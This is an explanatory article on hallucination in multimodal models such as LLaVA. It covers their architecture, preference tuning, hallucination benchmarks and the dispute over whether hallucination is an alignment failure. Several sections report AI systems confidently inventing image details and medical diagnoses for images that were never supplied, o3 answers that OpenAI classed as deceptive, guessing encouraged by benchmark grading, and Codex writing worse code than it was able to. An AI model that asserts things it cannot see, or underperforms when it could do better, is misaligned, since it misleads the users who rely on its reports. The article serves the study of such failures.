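# Hallucination as an alignment failure: preference tuning against factual errors in multimodal language models

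## How multimodal models work and what counts as a hallucination

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input (some also take audio or video) and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about what a picture shows. The answers are often fluent but partly wrong. For example, a model may describe a woman sitting on a bench when the photograph contains no bench. Researchers call this hallucination, which here means a statement in the answer that the image does not support. A statement that the image supports is called grounded.

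Researchers disagree about what causes these errors. Some treat hallucination as an alignment failure. They argue that the model receives the evidence but does not base its answer on it, so developers should train it to prefer grounded answers over ungrounded ones. Others argue that the model lacks the knowledge and guesses. Knowing what each part of the model does, and which parts each stage of training changes, helps in following this dispute.

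### The parts of a model

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes modern multimodal models as a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. One of the simplest examples is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues built almost entirely from existing components (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains and how it relates to the rest of the image. LLaVA takes its encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The patches are 14 pixels wide, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 vectors.

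A language model also works on vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), but the encoder's vectors mean nothing to it as they stand. The connector translates them. In LLaVA the connector is a single matrix of learned weights, W. If Z holds the encoder's vectors, the language model receives

H = W · Z

where the vectors in H have the same length as the vectors for words. From there on the picture is simply a stretch of extra tokens in the input, next to the user's question.

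The language model is Vicuna, an open chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA. It produces the answer one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens x₁, x₂ and so on:

p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × …

Every token depends on both the image and the words already written, and the formula doesn't fix how much each should count. After "a knife and a", the text alone makes "fork" likely, whether or not the picture contains one. This expectation is called a language prior. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) showed its effect in an older generation of captioning models. One model described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" although there was no fork. A second model, given only the image, predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot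 and a dining table. A third, given only the preceding words, ranked "fork" first.

### How developers train the parts and join them

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order of training. Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, on large collections of images and of text. They then align the two on captioned images, and finally tune the joined model on instructions about images.

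For the alignment stage, Liu and colleagues filtered a web collection of captioned images down to 595,000 pairs. Each training example asks for a brief description of an image, and the original caption serves as the correct answer. Training changes only the matrix W, which learns to translate the encoder's output for the language model. The encoder and the language model stay frozen, so neither learns anything new about the world or about pictures.

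Instruction tuning came next, with 158,000 samples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. This stage updated the connector and the language model but again kept the encoder frozen. GPT-4 wrote the samples without access to the images. It accepted only text at the time, so the team gave it human captions and a list of objects with their coordinates, and it wrote as if it were looking at the photograph.

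This stage teaches the model to answer the user's question. It raised LLaVA's score from 21.5 to 85.1 on a test of 90 questions about 30 photographs. A text-only GPT-4 judged the answers, and a score of 100 would mean parity with answers that GPT-4 had written from correct descriptions of the pictures. The judge weighed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail together, so the higher score does not show that the tuned model hallucinates less. It may even hallucinate more. When Li and colleagues asked for short captions, 32.7% of LLaVA's named at least one object that was not there, against 13.0% for OSCAR, a smaller and older captioning model. Length may explain part of that gap, since LLaVA's captions were long, while InstructBLIP, another instruction-tuned model, wrote very short ones and erred in only 3.7% of them.

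Most research on preference tuning uses LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the single matrix with a small two-layer network, raised the image resolution to 336 pixels and moved to a newer Vicuna. They used 558,000 pairs for alignment and 665,000 samples for instruction tuning. The instruction-tuning set includes the original 158,000 samples, 40,000 text-only conversations and a large share of short-answer questions from academic datasets. The first LLaVA had seen few yes/no questions in training and tended to answer "yes" to all of them, and the short-answer questions fixed this.

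LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with seven billion parameters, joins a 24-layer encoder to a 32-layer language model, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). It is convenient for experiments because all its training data are public and even the 13-billion-parameter version trains in about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. But it is a small model from 2023, so results obtained on it may not hold for the much larger models people use now.

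Preference tuning comes after all these stages. It uses preference pairs: two answers to the same image and question, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Instruction tuning gives the model only answers to imitate, while a preference pair also includes one to move away from. Training on many pairs is meant to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. If the rejected answers repeatedly include invented objects and the preferred ones do not, researchers hope the model will also invent fewer objects when it describes new images. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, paid about $3,000 for 10,000 such comparisons by crowdworkers. Their guide for the workers includes a photograph of a crowded shopping street. The first answer mentions a car and a truck, and the second mentions a man holding an umbrella.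 All of these are marked as invented, but the second answer is still marked as having fewer hallucinations. A preferred answer can therefore contain errors, since it only has to be better than the alternative.

### Two kinds of error in one photograph

Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA on a photograph of a restaurant meal. It shows a bowl of ramen in the centre with a spoon in it, chopsticks to the right of the bowl, still in their paper wrapper, and nori on the left. Suppose a model answers that the chopsticks are unwrapped and lying across the bowl, and that nori is a kind of spinach.

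Both statements are false, but only the first, about the chopsticks, is a hallucination in the sense used here, because the photograph contradicts it. The second is a factual error about the world, which a model could make with no image at all. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether a different photograph could make the statement true. One could for the statement about the chopsticks, but none could for the statement about nori, because nori is seaweed.

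Published work does not always separate "input-conflicting" errors from "fact-conflicting" ones. Sun and colleagues cite a taxonomy that does, but their instructions to crowdworkers define hallucinations as inaccuracies that either the image or real-world knowledge fails to support. Preferences collected under that definition can reward corrections of either kind.

A photograph can neither confirm nor refute some statements, such as a model's claim that the diner ordered the ramen for lunch. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "intrinsic hallucination" for an object that the image rules out and "extrinsic hallucination" for one that nobody can verify from the image. Both count as hallucinations here, since the image supports neither. Some questions also require both visual recognition and knowledge. To name the restaurant in the ramen photograph, a model has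 to pick up the visual clues and know the chain, and a wrong name does not reveal which of the two was missing.

### An attempt at a single definition

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first posted in December 2025, proposes a single scheme to cover the competing uses of the word. In the revised version, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue that people should specify three things before calling an answer a hallucination. The reference world model determines what is true for the task, the view is the portion of that world available to the model, and the conflict policy determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Every claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false.

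For image-text models, visual evidence may define the truth. The paper also borrows a distinction from HallusionBench, an earlier benchmark, between language hallucination, where strong priors override the visual evidence, and visual illusion, where perception itself fails. None of the paper's four worked examples involves an image, but the ramen photograph fits the scheme. If the reference world is the contents of the photograph, the model has the whole photograph in view, and the photograph overrides anything the model has memorised, then the claim about the chopsticks is false and the answer contains a hallucination. The claim about lunch is unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination, which makes this definition narrower than the one used here. Whether the claim about the nori counts depends on whether the evaluator included general knowledge in the reference world.

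That last case is a good argument for the proposal because two benchmarks can classify the same sentence differently and both be correct. A reader can only find out why if the reference worlds of both benchmarks are documented.

The proposal's exclusions are less convincing. Liu and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for wrong beliefs about the world and exclude "incentive" errors, in which training has taught a model to sound confident although it may register its own uncertainty. But their formal definition depends only on whether the claims in the answer are false. An invented fork is false whether it comes from a wrong internal picture or from a habit of confident guessing, and readers cannot tell which from the answer alone. In discussing benchmarks, Liu and colleagues even acknowledge that a model with an excellent internal world model could still hallucinate through overconfident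 statements. Whether hallucination is an alignment failure turns on the difference between these two causes, which the definition does not separate.

### How researchers count hallucinations

The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced because the existing scores for captions did not reliably penalise invented objects. The woman on the missing bench is their example. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, while another model's correct caption for the same photograph scored 0.54. CHAIR checks the objects instead, and comes in two versions:

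CHAIRi = wrong object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one wrong object ÷ all captions

The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench. One of the three mentions is wrong, so the caption's CHAIRi is 33%, and that one error is enough for CHAIRs to count the whole caption as hallucinated.

The count covers 80 types of object from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects and human captions. A list of synonyms maps words to types, so that "player" counts as a person, and a separate rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if either the labels or the human captions include it. Both sources are necessary because people leave things out of captions and the labels miss some things that people call a table.

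Researchers now apply CHAIR to much longer texts than the single sentences it scored in 2018. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses it on answers of up to 512 tokens about 500 random MSCOCO images, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same limit and asks for a detailed description of the image. Under CHAIRs, a single hallucinated object makes the whole description count as wrong.

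CHAIR doesn't measure what a caption omits, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, or object coverage, which is the share of the objects in the image that the answer names. To see why the two are reported together, suppose a picture contains eight objects: a table, a chair, a bowl, a cup, a knife, a bottle, an apple and a banana. Caption A reads "A table with a bowl, a cup, a knife and a fork." Caption B reads "A bowl on a table."

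| | Correct objects | Wrong objects | CHAIRi | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 4 | 1 | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% |
| Caption B | 2 | 0 | 0 ÷ 2 = 0% | 2 ÷ 8 = 25% |

Caption B has a perfect CHAIRi score but contains half as much information as caption A. Training a model to write captions like B instead of A removes every hallucination without improving how well it describes the picture, and this shows up only in the coverage column.

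*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures coverage as well as hallucination, using 1,004 hand-annotated images and the prompt "Describe this image." Its four scores are a version of CHAIRi, coverage (Cover), the share of answers with any hallucinated object (Hal), and the share of named objects that come from a list of absent things the annotators thought a model would be likely to hallucinate (Cog). LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR of 7.8%, coverage of 51.0% and a Hal of 36.4%. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model, did better on all three, with 4.6%, 67.1% and 30.7%. A separate part of AMBER has yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and whether two objects touch.

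CHAIR scores on AMBER and MSCOCO are not directly comparable. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that AMBER computes a score for each caption and averages the scores, while the MSCOCO version pools the mentions from all captions before computing a score. If one caption has one wrong mention out of five and another has none out of two, averaging their scores gives 10%, while pooling gives one wrong mention in seven, or about 14%.

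POPE uses questions instead of captions. Li and colleagues ask six questions about each of 500 images, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and half of the questions are about an object that is absent. The absent objects come from three sets of increasing difficulty. The random set contains objects picked by chance, the popular set contains the objects most frequent in the whole collection, and the adversarial set contains objects that usually appear together with what is in the picture. For example, if a photograph showed a knife but no fork, the adversarial question would be about a fork. Later studies often run all three sets on three image collections, which gives the 27,000 questions that *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes. POPE was still in use in September 2026, when *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language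 Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) appeared.

The main POPE score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right) with recall (how many of the objects present get a "yes"). A useful baseline is a model that answers "yes" to everything, which has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7. The first LLaVA scored only 67.0 on the adversarial set and answered "yes" 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues report 84.2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same type of question.

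MMHal-Bench is closer to ordinary use. Sun and colleagues wrote 96 open questions, each about one image, in eight categories that include colours and shapes, counting, spatial relations and objects that are not there. One question is whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry. The bread has no jam, but LLaVA answered yes. The team picked questions on which a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated, so a high error rate here does not describe everyday performance. GPT-4 grades the answers, again from text alone, using the question, a list of what the image contains, a human reference answer and the model's answer. In a check on the answers of two models, it agreed with human judges 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. That figure does not cover the finer quality grade that the benchmark also reports.

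## What it means to call hallucination an alignment failure

Between September 2023 and February 2024, four research teams proposed using preference tuning to reduce hallucination in multimodal models, though they explained the errors differently. Developers already used preference tuning to make text-only models follow people's wishes.

### Four explanations for one remedy

Sun and colleagues argue that a shortage of multimodal instruction-tuning data can leave vision and language misaligned, so that the model hallucinates, writing text that isn't grounded in the image. They note that LLaVA's instruction-tuning set is tiny compared with Flan, a collection of more than 100 million examples for tuning text-only models.

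In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) attribute hallucination partly to the training signal. Instruction tuning never marks an answer as wrong, so they think the model has trouble learning to distinguish accurate description from invention. They also attribute it to false training text. Captions from the web mention things that the picture does not show, and GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote most instruction data from text annotations. Random cropping, a common way to vary training images, can cut out an object that the caption still mentions. Training on such examples teaches the model to describe absent objects, and the obvious remedy is better data.

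The evidence that models need negative feedback is mixed. Sun and colleagues used their reward model, which scores answers, to filter out between 30% and 70% of LLaVA's training data. They then tuned LLaVA on the rest, and its MMHal-Bench score barely changed. They suspect that the model needed to see bad answers marked as bad, though they add that their filter may have been too weak. But Yu and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of questions about images with human answers, significantly reduced hallucination without any rejected answers. Good demonstrations also helped in Sun and colleagues' own tests on a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA, where more human-annotated data in instruction tuning raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.3 to 1.8. Preference-based training then raised it to 2.1.

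Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, are the least committed to a particular account of what causes hallucination. They treat freedom from hallucination as a preference, meaning that the model should favour an accurate answer over a hallucinated one about the same image. A developer could choose this training objective without any theory of why the model errs.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They write that a model can hallucinate even when its language model gets facts right and its vision encoder has "sufficiently complete representations" of the image. They argue that poor alignment between the modalities lets common patterns in the training text outweigh the image. If they are right, the model already has all the information it needs to answer correctly.

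Their evidence for this is thin. In one demonstration, they added noise to a photograph and looked at how the model would continue "there are a knife and". At some noise levels, it rated "fork" above the correct word, "plate". That shows the influence of a language prior, but noise also destroys visual detail. A person could still recognise the picture, but the encoder may not have been able to. They also compared attention maps, which show how much weight a model puts on each part of its input as it writes. In two examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B put more weight on the image after preference tuning. Neither demonstration measures whether the encoder's representations were sufficient.

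### Two senses of "alignment"

The word "alignment" has two meanings in this argument. Modality alignment is how well the language part of a model uses what the vision part represents. Intent alignment is whether a model does what its user wants when it is able to.

The case for preference tuning treats hallucination as a problem of modality alignment, then applies a tool built for intent alignment. Zhou and colleagues attribute hallucination to an imperfect procedure for joining a model's separately trained parts. They call hallucination an alignment issue and apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers developed to fit text-only models to human preferences and which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Sun and colleagues take a similar approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict human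 choices and the language model then learns to score well on it. They describe RLHF as a proven way to align text-based systems and adapt it to "multimodal alignment".

This step also assumes that the model can already produce the good answer. Preference tuning works best when a model can produce both the good answer and the bad one, and only needs to learn which to give. A text-only model that can write both a polite and a rude reply is an easy case. A multimodal model with poor modality alignment may be unable to produce the good answer.

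Suppose that LLaVA's encoder represents wrapped and unwrapped chopsticks differently, but the connector turns both into the same vectors. The language model then receives identical input for two different photographs. Unless the connector changes, preference pairs can change the model's answers about chopsticks, or train it to avoid the subject, but cannot make it describe both photographs correctly. If instead the vectors differ and the language model doesn't use the difference, preference pairs could train it to do so. Both faults count as poor modality alignment, but only in the second case was the model able to do what its user wanted.

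### Could the model have given the right answer?

OpenAI's researchers met the same problem in 2021 with Codex, a language model that completes computer programs. When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it otherwise did. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) proposes a way to decide whether such behaviour is misalignment. Since it is unclear whether a model can intend anything, the test looks only at what the model does and what it could do. A model counts as intent misaligned if it gives one output, B, when the user would prefer another, A, provided that two conditions hold:

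- The model is capable of giving A.
- The model is capable of telling situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

A model can be "capable" of a task even if its ability is hidden. It counts as capable if an existing ability can be brought out by a better prompt or by fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used. It also counts as capable if it succeeds at another task that requires the same ability.

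The team tested Codex on 158 programming problems. Some prompts began with three correct solutions to other problems, and others with three subtly wrong ones. Codex did better after the correct solutions, so it was capable of better code than it wrote after the wrong ones. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code despite earlier bugs helped only a little. To meet the second condition for misalignment, the team assumed that a little fine-tuning could teach Codex to recognise such an instruction. They concluded that Codex was misaligned.

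They also considered a robustness failure, in which a strange enough prompt might confuse a model so much that it is unable to write good code in response. They thought this unlikely to matter much because Codex had seen plenty of poor code in training. They offered the two conditions as sufficient for misalignment and acknowledged that the definition has problems.

In the ramen photograph, the user wants to hear that the chopsticks are in their wrapper (A), and the model says that they are unwrapped (B). The test's second condition is easy to meet, because a model can surely tell a request for a description from a request for a story. The diagnosis therefore depends on the first condition, whether the model was capable of A. It was if it reliably answers correctly when someone asks directly about the wrapper. If it advises the diner to tear open the paper before eating, it must have detected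 the paper. But if no prompt and no modest amount of tuning gets the right answer, the failure is one of perception, and "misaligned" is the wrong word. The failure could also be one of robustness, since a model trained on everyday photographs may fail on a chest X-ray even though every relevant detail is visible.

By this standard, the claim of Zhou and colleagues requires both a good encoder and a language model that can use what the encoder supplies, at least after a little training. Yu and colleagues used preference tuning to cut object hallucination by 34.8% with only 1,400 corrected answers, far less data than pre-training uses. Such a reduction alone does not prove that the model had this hidden ability, because a model can also hallucinate less by naming fewer objects. A lower hallucination rate is evidence of the ability only if the model also describes correctly what it used to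 get wrong.

### Errors from missing knowledge

According to the rival account, the model lacks the knowledge and guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalize this account mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their examples are all text-only, but their definition of a language model allows for multimodal inputs.

Their central idea is that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1 ÷ E, where E is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If V is the number of valid answers, then

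error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V ÷ E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, here the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their frequency in the training distribution. Ordinary pre-training keeps δ small.

Birthdays show how the formula works. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so V ÷ E is about 0.5%. If a model sorts 10% of the statements wrongly, it will get at least 19.5% minus δ of birthdays wrong when it writes. No pattern connects people with their birthdays, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an approximate minimum for the error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model, meaning one fresh from pre-training, should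 get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

Hallucination is not inevitable, however. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound applies to calibrated base models and may not hold after later training.

A question about a photograph differs from a question about someone's birthday because the input contains the answer. Kalai and colleagues discuss a closer parallel, the question of how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. The prompt contains the word, but the model receives it as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters, much as LLaVA receives vectors for image patches rather than pixels. Kalai and colleagues classify the mistake as the error of a poor model. Yet DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by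 step, spells the word out and counts correctly, so the input was sufficient for a model that used it better. If a prompt to spell out the word would also have corrected DeepSeek-V3's answer, the Codex criterion would count that model as capable, and its mistake would resemble the failure that Zhou and colleagues describe in images.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers instead tune their models to do well on benchmarks, most of which reward guessing.

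Suppose a model is asked a multiple-choice question with four options about a shop sign too blurred for it to read. A guess has a 25% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing earns 0.25 − 0.75k on average, which is negative when k exceeds one third.

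Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks announce a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains from answering exactly when p is greater than t:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer with a 25% chance | Answer with an 80% chance | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 |
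| 50% | 1 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.50 | −1.00 | 0 |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

In one review of ten popular benchmarks, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". POPE does the same, since its questions call for a yes or a no. Among measures for longer answers, by contrast, CHAIR does not penalise omissions, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench. Pressure from benchmarks therefore explains a confident wrong "yes" on POPE better than it explains an invented object in a long description.

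### How imitation can teach a model to make things up

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a 2023 talk on truthfulness that instruction tuning itself causes language models to guess. The technology news site The Decoder reported on the talk, and Goldberg (2023) explained the argument at length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

Instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce the correct answer to each question. If the model has already learned the relevant facts, this teaches it to express them. If it hasn't, it may memorise that one answer, which does little harm. But developers want the model to generalise, and the general behaviour such an example teaches is to produce something that looks like an answer whether or not the model has learned the facts. Developers can't remove these examples because they don't know which facts the model has learned. In reinforcement learning,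 the model writes its own answers and gets a low score when an invented one is wrong, which discourages it from inventing answers.

An earlier post, Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, puts the point in a formula. Let x be what a human demonstrator writes and h be something that the demonstrator can see and the model cannot. A model that imitates perfectly writes x with probability

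P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) · P(h)

A model can learn to guess details it cannot see and describe them as if it had seen them. Suppose a model cannot tell whether certain photographs of tables include a fork, and 60% of them do. The people who wrote the training descriptions could see the forks and mentioned every one. The model learns to mention a fork 60% of the time, whether or not one is there. It invents a fork in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the pictures and misses a real one in another 24%, and its descriptions sound equally sure in all of them.

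This argument may not apply to images. Goldberg limits it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. For tasks based on a supplied text, such as writing a summary, Goldberg thinks imitation works very well. Describing a picture seems to be this second kind of task, since the user supplies the picture.

Sun and colleagues argue that the people who write training answers do not know how well the model perceives the image. Their answers may include details that the model cannot make out, and learning to copy those details trains it to guess. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training answers from human captions, so the answers reflect what people saw in the photographs, which may be more than the encoder captured.

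The argument has critics. One reader replied to Goldberg that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, models trained by imitation hallucinated less than models trained with RLHF. Another reader answered that this was true only of the largest model. A third wondered whether fine-tuning that changes all of a model's weights might teach it the missing facts.

### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

Two studies from 2024 tested the argument on text. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues first tested which factual questions PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, could already answer. They asked each question with ten different prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and counted the fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

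The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the damage came when it finally did learn them. With half of the facts unknown, its accuracy on new questions was 43.0% if training stopped at the best moment and 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model has learned. Learning unknown facts hurt the model slightly more than learning known ones helped it. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. This suggests that the model had learned to answer questions without knowing the answers, as we would expect from Schulman's argument.

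When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", the model declined 41.3% of the test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right. Counted over 100 test questions, with training stopped at the best moment, the two versions compare as follows:

| Training label for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors are free | Score if an error costs 1 |
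|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 43.0 | −14.0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 36.3 | 13.9 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, the model that makes more than twice as many errors scores higher. The ranking reverses once the grader deducts about a fifth of a point for each error.

One of their results fits the alignment account better. The most useful training facts were those the model already got right some of the time. Training on these raised its accuracy on similar facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it consistently got right. Evidently, fine-tuning can help a model use knowledge it already has more reliably.

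In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and found that it responds to unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that was paired with unfamiliar questions in training. In one multiple-choice experiment, the answers to unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards the same even split, while on familiar ones it still favoured the correct letter.

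The team labelled unfamiliar trivia questions in the training data "I don't know", and the model declined more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to examples regardless of familiarity, it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at similar rates. A model therefore learns when to decline only if the refusals in its training data match the gaps in its knowledge.

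Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options then has an expected reward of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for declining was also −3, but declined to answer them when it was 0.

For longer texts, the team needed a reward model to score each answer, but the reward model also had gaps in its knowledge. After supervised fine-tuning, 47% of the facts in the model's biographies were true. Reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model raised this to 53%, and using a reward model trained to avoid overrating claims on unfamiliar subjects raised it to 64%.

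Each study used a single text-only model. If the pattern carries over, a multimodal model that can't make out a picture will fall back on the descriptions that came with hard pictures in its training data. Many of LLaVA's were detailed and written as if the author were looking at the photograph.

### Three cases

A hallucination can arise in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Case | What happens | What to expect | Remedy |
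|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The model lacks the detail and has no sign that it does | The error persists however the user asks | A better encoder, sharper images or more training data |
| Unused information | The model has the detail but follows a language prior or a habit | The right answer appears under some prompts | Preference tuning towards grounded answers |
| Assertion without information | The model lacks the detail, could register that, and answers anyway | Specific, confident answers that follow training patterns | Rewards for admitting uncertainty, or the missing information itself |

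The knowledge-gap account attributes hallucination to missing information, while the alignment account, as Zhou and colleagues state it, attributes it to unused information. Both accounts apply when a model makes a claim without the information to support it. For example, if a user asks for the name on a blurred shop sign, the model lacks the information to give the name, but it can still give the best available answer, "I can't read the sign". If it can also tell legible signs from illegible ones, making up a name meets both conditions of the Codex criterion, so the error is an alignment failure as well as a knowledge gap. The experiments with "I don't know" labels show that text models can learn this kind of distinction from modest fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues also call a model "aligned" if it correctly signals its uncertainty.

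An example from Sun and colleagues shows how easily the cases get mixed up. A photograph shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it, and the question asks for the rider's gender. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman. After preference-based training, their model answered that the motorcycle was parked and that the image did not give enough information about the rider's gender. This answer is more cautious, but it treats information the model failed to use as missing from the image. It mentions that the motorcycle was parked but not that there was no rider.

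The other photograph shows an airport with the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The trained model answered that the airport was George Bush Intercontinental and that the sign gave the name. Sun and colleagues present this answer as an example of greater helpfulness, but the slogan names only the city, which has two large airports, so it does not establish which one is shown.

Preference tuning can even make a model more likely to assert things it has no information about. Zhou and colleagues use LLaVA's original training answers as the preferred answer in each pair. If those answers contain details that the model cannot see, training on these pairs rewards the model for stating them, just as imitation does. Gekhman and colleagues raise the possibility that DPO can add new knowledge in this way, but they studied only supervised fine-tuning.

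## Finding the cause of an error and choosing the remedy

Suppose a photograph shows a knife beside a plate, and LLaVA-1.5 answers "a fork" when a user asks what is next to the knife. The answer alone does not show whether the model lacked the detail, had it but did not use it, or guessed when it could have admitted uncertainty. Six tests help distinguish these cases. The first five need only prompts and edited pictures, so they also work on commercial models. The sixth needs the model's internal vectors, which outsiders can get only from open models.

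### Remove the image

The quickest test is to ask the same question without the photograph. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the two answers as

r(image) = M(x, q) and r(no image) = M(∅, q)

where M is the model, x the image and q the question. If the model answers "a fork" both times, the question alone was enough to produce the error, and a language prior is the likely cause. If the answer changes, the photograph had some influence and the model may have misread it. *Mirage Probes* treats a match only as a proxy, since nobody can tell from an answer whether the model used the image to produce it.

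Models often answer questions about missing images as if the images were there. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote questions about images in 20 categories but supplied no images. The models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The rate rose to 90–100% for most models when the prompts included extra instructions that evaluators commonly add. The invented details included car number plates and medical diagnoses. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times about each of five kinds of missing medical image, it reported diseases more often than normal findings.

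The same team measured how much of a benchmark score survives without images:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly with images and 60% without has a mirage score of 75%. Four frontier models averaged 70–80% on six widely used benchmarks. Some of this is luck, since random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, but some comes from patterns in the questions. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat both the frontier models and human radiologists on the held-out test set. The no-image test is therefore more informative about wrong answers than about right ones. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that there was no image and asked to guess, so a tester should remove the image without changing the prompt.

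OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports a missing-image test. The company removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and classed 87% of responses from its older o3 model as deceptive, against 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5*, describes the failures as confident answers about images that did not exist. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The test closely resembles that training, so the drop may overstate how well this behavior carries over to other situations.

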